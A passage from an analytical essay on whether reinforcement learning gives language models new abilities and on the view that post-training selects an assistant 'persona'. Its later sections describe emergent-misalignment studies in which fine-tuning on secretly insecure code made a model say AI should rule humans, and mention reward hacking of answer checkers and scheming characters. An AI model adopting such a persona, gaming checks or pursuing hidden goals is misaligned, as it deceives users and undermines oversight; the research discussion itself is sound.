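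They also found that the base model assigns high probability, token by token, to the RL-trained model's solutions, and they conclude that these solutions were already in its distribution. The measurement covers only two problems. It also averages over tokens, and a long text can be extremely unlikely as a whole even if its average score is good. If the base model gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 1/1.2 (about 83%), it would produce that exact text about once in 10⁷⁹ tries. The comparison therefore shows that the solutions are typical of the base model in style, but only the repeated tries show that it can solve the problem.

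### When "already there" says little

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each try has a one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching a given 1,000-token solution. The distinction between a function that is present in a network and one that the network could merely express therefore applies to behaviour too.

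A solution that the base model finds once in a billion tries is an intermediate case. The probability of it appearing in 256 tries is about one in four million, and an even chance of seeing it would take almost 700 million tries. If training raised that rate to 50%, it would be true that the base model could already find the solution, but this would explain almost nothing because it leaves out how training found it.

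*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that RL can learn a response with a manageable number of steps and rewards if the base model's probability of producing it is at most polynomially small. This means that the probability shrinks no faster than some inverse power of the problem's size. In the worst case, though, any post-training method may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model.

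Whether a solution is new also depends on whether we look at single steps or the whole solution. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in ten billion tries. If RL raises the success rate on every step to 90%, the model finds the proof in about 35% of its tries. RL has then made the proof practical to find using only steps that the base model could already produce.

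RL can reach such a proof if each step is rewarded separately, as when Arthur's combination lock keeps each correct letter in place. Clay and colleagues tested this on a competition problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of tries. Training with a reward only for the right answer raised this to 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit for each of five intermediate results, it rose to 92.2%. In the film-line task, a reward for getting closer to the line took Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for the all-or-nothing reward.

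Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that RL can teach behaviour that is nearly absent from the base model, but their results support a weaker claim. By Yue's standard, a solution that appears in 3.9% of tries is well within the base model's abilities. The models that started at 0.00% on the competition problem never solved it, even with step-by-step rewards, though they earned more partial credit as training went on. The researchers also built the reward from a known solution, so the method can't be used without one.

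*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for the other side. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, several times as long as in the experiment above, on a varied set of tasks that included logic puzzles. They used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with the current model. The trained model did better than its starting point at both small and large k, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed at no matter how many tries it had.

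The periodic resets work like the repeated rounds of selection that, in Godfrey-Smith's account, help new variants to arise, since each stage of training can move further from the original model. But the result doesn't settle the dispute, because the model had already trained on solutions from a stronger one and so started with a richer repertoire than an ordinary base model. Some of the tasks were also puzzles that pretraining text probably covers poorly, which leaves more for RL to add.

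Cai and colleagues combined the two sources of new abilities. They sorted problems by how many tries a model needed, up to 256, and chose 20 hard ones: ten that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 tries and ten that it only just failed to solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20, then with ordinary RL, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the share of problems solved within 256 tries (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base model, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

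The teacher's solutions act as new variants, which RL then makes common. This suggests that RL in these experiments was limited by too little variation rather than by weak selection. The experiments don't show that RL alone can add abilities, because the model received new solutions from the teacher in every cycle.

Outside language models, RL can clearly teach a network abilities it did not start with. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from random play, without human games. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible actions. Also, one of the two players wins every game of Go, so even random play produces a useful signal, whereas a language model gets no signal from a set of eight sampled answers that are all wrong.

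These comparisons use open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond its base, and outsiders cannot run this comparison when a company releases only the finished model. A longer run with more varied tasks could give results closer to those in *ProRL*.

### Assistants as selected characters

A pretrained model's repertoire may include characters as well as solutions and circuits. Predicting text requires predicting what many kinds of people would write, so pretraining teaches the model to imitate many characters. Post-training may then work mainly by choosing one of them.

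An odd result from 2025 led several groups towards this view. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, but only the original examples suggested that the assistant was untrustworthy.

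In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary method that can also find readable features in random transformers, to compare how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, became much more active. In ordinary text, it responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

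The effect of strengthening the feature is a causal test that a random network could not pass, whereas a readable label would be weak evidence by itself. The feature also existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which changed how much it influenced the model, and a small amount of further training reversed that change. This makes it one of the better examples of selection in a large model.

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, turns this into a general account. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of training data, one should ask what sort of character would have written it.

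A simplified calculation shows why narrow data could have broad effects. Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that an honest assistant would write secretly insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example of such code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so three examples multiply them by 125,000, which makes the malicious character about 125 times as likely as the honest one. Other malicious behavior then becomes more likely too. This updating has the same form as the replicator equation, since each character's probability rises or falls according to how well it predicts the data compared with the average across characters.

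Three objections limit how much this account can explain.

**Almost any behaviour fits some character.** If researchers choose the character after seeing the result, no result can prove the account wrong. It makes predictions only if they name the character in advance, as they could have done for the security class.

**The assistant character may be partly new.** Before 2022, little text contained anything like a patient expert who immediately answers every question. Anthropic's account allows for this because it holds that post-training refines the character as well as selecting it, but refinement is a form of development, not selection. How much of a present-day assistant comes from selection and how much from refinement is an open question.

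**Most of the evidence comes from light training.** We would expect a model trained on a few thousand examples to stay close to its pretrained features. Long RL runs reward behaviour that may not come from any author in the pretraining data, such as tricking the program that checks an answer. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether the character the network plays fully explains its behaviour or whether the network could have goals apart from that character.

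The selection account also strengthens part of the 2021 argument about unwanted reasoners. A random network does not contain a deceptive agent in any useful sense, but a pretrained language model has been trained on many stories about machines that deceive their makers, and with a suitable prompt it can write dialogue for such a machine. Post-training could strengthen that character if it fit the training data better than an honest one. Still, writing convincing dialogue for a schemer is much easier than consistently pursuing a hidden goal across thousands of different situations, and the evidence on persona features concerns something closer to writing the dialogue.
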